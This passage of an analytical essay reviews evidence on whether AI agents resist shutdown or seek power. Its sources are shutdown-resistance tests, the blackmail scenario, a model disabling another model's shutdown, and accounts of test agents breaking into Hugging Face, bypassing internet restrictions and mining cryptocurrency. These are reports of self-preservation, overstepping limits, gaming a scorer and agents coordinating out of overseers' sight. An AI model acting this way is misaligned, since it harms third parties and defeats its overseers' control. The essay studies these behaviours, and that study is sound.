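| Power as a means | Stops resisting, unless it has further goals | Stops resisting if obeying is part of its goal | Long or ambitious tasks |
| Imitation | Depends on the story | Depends on the character | Dramatic situations |
| Overzealous task completion | Stops resisting | Resists less | Hard tasks, after training that rewarded shortcuts |

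More than one explanation may be true. Seeking power as a means and overzealous task completion are especially hard to tell apart, because both lead an agent to take whatever access helps with its task. One difference is that overzealousness, as a habit, can continue after it stops being useful.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

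In those runs, the models had no instruction to allow the shutdown. When the user's message included one, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the user explained that it should shut down even if this interrupted its task, but in only 2% when the user said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

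Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. The position of the instruction probably explains the gap. According to the study's abstract, as quoted by a reader on Human Progress, models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. It would be strange if a survival drive depended on where in the prompt an instruction appeared. Palisade thought the most likely cause was that reinforcement learning had taught some models to prioritize finishing tasks over following instructions carefully.

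Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tested that idea at Google DeepMind. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar set of problems and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was to request the problem that would shut it down.

| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No warning about shutdown | 7% |
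| Warning that it might have to shut down and must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the model's resistance, because many of the failures were attempts to submit answers early or save its work. The clearer instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and the smaller o4-mini.

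A drive to survive should have had its strongest effect when the model was told it would be wiped and replaced, but this made no difference. The model also did not object to being shut down after it had finished its task. Both results fit power-seeking as a means to an end and overzealous task completion much better than they fit a drive for dominance. They cannot rule out a weak preference for survival, since a model with no failures in 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also found that Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well than the new ones.

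Gemini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the notice might be part of a puzzle. It did so in 33% of the failures without a warning, and in 89% of the much smaller number of failures with one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's team compared this to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the real challenge is to take it anyway.

Thorstad considers the tests weak evidence of a catastrophic danger, partly because none of the shutdowns would have prevented harm. He also thinks the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 may be evidence against widespread resistance. That reading is fair for runs with a clear instruction, but o3 and GPT-5 resisted most of the time without one, and people who deploy agents will not always remember to include it.

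In the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one of the DeepMind researchers distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, training has given the model a lasting tendency to preserve itself. The researcher thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results.

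A critic replied that the narrow kind is dangerous enough, because an AI could work out afresh in each session that survival and resources would help with its current task. It could then seek power consistently without any lasting wish for it. The researcher answered that if people can set the goal for each session, they can also add a constraint that outranks it. The critic doubted that anyone could foresee every harmful action to forbid. The penalty in Russell's coffee example had the same weakness.

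### Blackmail in a fictional company

Another commenter cited a result that is harder to explain as a conflict between two instructions. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers put models in charge of a fictional company's email. A model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

When the company was also abandoning the goal it had given the AI, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers then removed the goal conflict by giving the AI no explicit goal and telling it that its replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. Most of the models still blackmailed the executive.

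If the models sought power only to protect the company's aims, the identical replacement should have removed their reason to seek it. Some wrote that they did not trust the description of the replacement, which would give them a reason to stay. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so their removal must be bad for it. A few immediately made statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from a mixture of an inherent desire to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

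Imitation is also a good explanation, because the scenario was theatrical. The email account contained exactly the secret a blackmailer would need, and sympathetic colleagues wrote about the AI's removal as though a friend were about to die. But the models were not just playing along with an obvious fiction, since Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

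Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards do not blackmail anyone in this test. That is encouraging, but the scenario is now famous and newer models often recognise tests.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes two later sets of experiments that support different conclusions. In one, a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress how important the goal was. The team said real companies almost never use such language in their prompts. This supports the explanation that the agents were overzealous about completing their task, largely because of how they were prompted.

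The other experiments tested whether models would protect one another. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune that her team's prompts did not stress the task at all, but Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a friendly history with. Saving another AI gives an agent no rank and does not finish its work, so neither a drive for dominance nor a drive to finish the task explains this well. The model may instead have picked up the behavior from stories people write, in which loyalty to a colleague is common.

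### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the event a "warning shot". The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately.

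Each agent had to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve data called a flag. The test contained 898 such tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

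The agents were trying to pass the test. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified weakness, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them as well. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags, without the several days of hacking.

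Much of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their own written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cautions that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. In this case, the agents' actions match what they wrote. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the discussion. A wish for power would not obviously depend on how hard an agent's task was.

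Training had encouraged this persistence. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model.

Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, reached a similar view of the agent's motives. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

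### Leaders without a contest for rank

The message board also showed, by accident, how agents form a hierarchy. According to METR, the agent that started the board met a newcomer about ten hours later that had the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent over its notes, reasoning that the newcomer could "take over research". An ambitious person probably wouldn't give up a following so easily.

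The newcomer became one of the main organisers and wrote about 10% of the assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. It reasoned that it should delegate rather than "own everything". Its influence was large, but agents seem to have followed it mostly because it was useful, which resembles prestige more than dominance.

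To help the group, some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task and would give information only to others. Organisers sent recruiters to find agents whose budgets had nearly run out, and the recruiters sometimes pressed them hard to take part. An agent with a strong drive to survive or beat the others should have refused. Hendrycks's argument about kin selection predicts that AIs would help their own copies, but selection over generations isn't needed to explain this case. OpenAI thinks the cooperation carried over from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

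The group could also overcome an agent's scruples, so in this incident willingness to follow other agents was at least as dangerous as a desire to lead them. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused outright, but over 90% of the 533 agents METR examined that were already using the board joined the attack, even though many recognised that it was outside their task.

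### The pause in September

OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August, and on 20 September another research model broke its limits. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a training task in which the agent had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. The agent could search only a stored copy of the web, and its search tool returned unrelated results. It bypassed the restriction and questioned a public chatbot.

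After checking that the chatbot worked, the agent sent it 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and the other four asked about ways to reach the wider internet. Wider access would also have helped with the search, so the episode fits the idea of seeking power as a means to an end, though on a very small scale.

OpenAI staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run after a person acknowledged the alert. Business Standard attributes the delay to confusion among staff and an automatic stop that did not work as expected, and mentions no resistance by the agent. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

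OpenAI also said its reward signal had already correctly penalised this kind of behaviour. That complicates the simplest explanation of overzealous task completion, that a model breaks rules because it was rewarded for doing so. A general habit of getting past obstacles, learned on thousands of other tasks, may be stronger than a penalty in one setting.

### Power beyond the task

None of these incidents began with an agent seeking power for no practical purpose. But at Hugging Face, some agents strayed far from their original tasks. OpenAI found that they stopped considering what would help with their own work and instead gathered access, credentials and information for the collective. One noted, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

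These agents treated useful things as worth collecting before they had a use for them. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and it happened within days. But the shared projects still served the common purpose of passing the test, and agents could lose interest in them when they failed. The organiser with the large budget seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once other agents had found nothing helpful there. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, two whose reasoning METR describes decided to wait.

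Ambition over months or years would need goals that outlast a single run. The closest thing to such goals was the information that agents left for others. OpenAI cleared a message board in early July, and agents built a new one within days. The research model had been in training while the first board existed, so it may have learned the idea there. Later agents found the new board and adopted earlier agents' habits, such as signing their messages.

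In a similar case, eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI's agents posted information on a German wiki so that it would survive if individual agents were terminated. When the administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ". The agents were protecting their notes rather than themselves, but a group that keeps its notes can continue a project after all its original members are gone. Long-term persistence is more plausible through shared notes than through a single agent that refuses to stop.

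The clearest report of an agent taking resources with no obvious connection to its task concerns ROME, an agent that used Alibaba's cloud computers. *Unintended subgoals* quotes its developers, Wang and colleagues, as saying that it diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Money is useful for almost any goal, so this could be instrumental convergence. It could also be imitation, because intruders often mine cryptocurrency with stolen computing power and much has been written about it. The quoted passage does not explain why the agent did it.

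Other unauthorised actions were more closely related to the assigned task. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. OpenAI says the model was looking for a way into the simulated network it had to attack. The institute thought the lack of clear instructions about how the model could use the internet might have contributed.

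### A hundredfold drop

Developers can greatly change this behaviour without retraining a model. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily agents attack outside systems during the same kind of task. The instructions and software that the company uses for customers could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

New instructions and software made a large difference to boundary crossing, which is evidence against a fixed drive that capable AI systems inevitably develop. The rise in probing during training also suggests a habit that grows when developers reward it, even by accident, which fits Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication. Neither result rules out a drive that instructions can hold in check. In Carlsmith's terms, the instructions may strengthen a model's inhibitions without changing its ambition.

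OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary in its technical report. Even rare misbehaviour would matter when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did in July.

### Boudry's reading and the replies

In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry calls today's language models "completely indifferent to being interrupted or shut down". He points out that no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate, although it cannot win while switched off. He thinks the blackmailing Claude was continuing a story whose every detail pointed towards blackmail. He still would not give such agents free access to email or a bank account, because he considers them unpredictable.

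A reader of Human Progress cited Palisade's results against Boudry. Boudry replied that the same models comply or resist depending on the wording, and that this is a sign of fragile local habits rather than an overarching goal. The reader agreed that the models have no stable drive to survive, but said that this doesn't make them "completely indifferent". If we can say that a model cares about answering a question, we can equally say that it cares about avoiding a shutdown that would stop it from answering.

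The reader is right about the wording, and Boudry is right that a lasting drive would produce more consistent behaviour. His account of the blackmail is harder to apply to the Hugging Face agents. He told the reader that the blackmailing model was not forming plans or tracking consequences over time, but the Hugging Face agents did both for days, on real computers, and changed their approach when it failed. Whether or not they were playing characters, they had several traits of agency.

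Zvi offers a less comforting interpretation in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, where he describes models that get around instructions and restrictions to complete a task as showing "early forms of instrumental convergence". The agents' search for access at Hugging Face fits this description, though that doesn't settle how much of the search they reasoned out and how much was habit. Access that helps with a test is also far short of control over people.

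As a safeguard, Boudry proposes giving AI only conditional goals, such as optimising something while it is running and subject to further instructions. He also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results show that a clear order of priority can work very well in a simple test. But in September, an OpenAI agent got round its restrictions even though its reward already penalised doing so.

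Boudry accepts that an AI able to take over the world would need long-term planning, stable dispositions and a tendency to preserve itself, and that it would then have real goals. He denies that greater intelligence or longer planning would automatically produce such a system. A reader of his later essay *What Does AI Want?* replied that agents already pursue goals for short periods, that these periods are growing quickly, and that agents with a fairly coherent identity over long periods will probably come soon. The periods are growing, but mostly on tasks that people set, and an agent can work on such a task for a month without having any project of its own.
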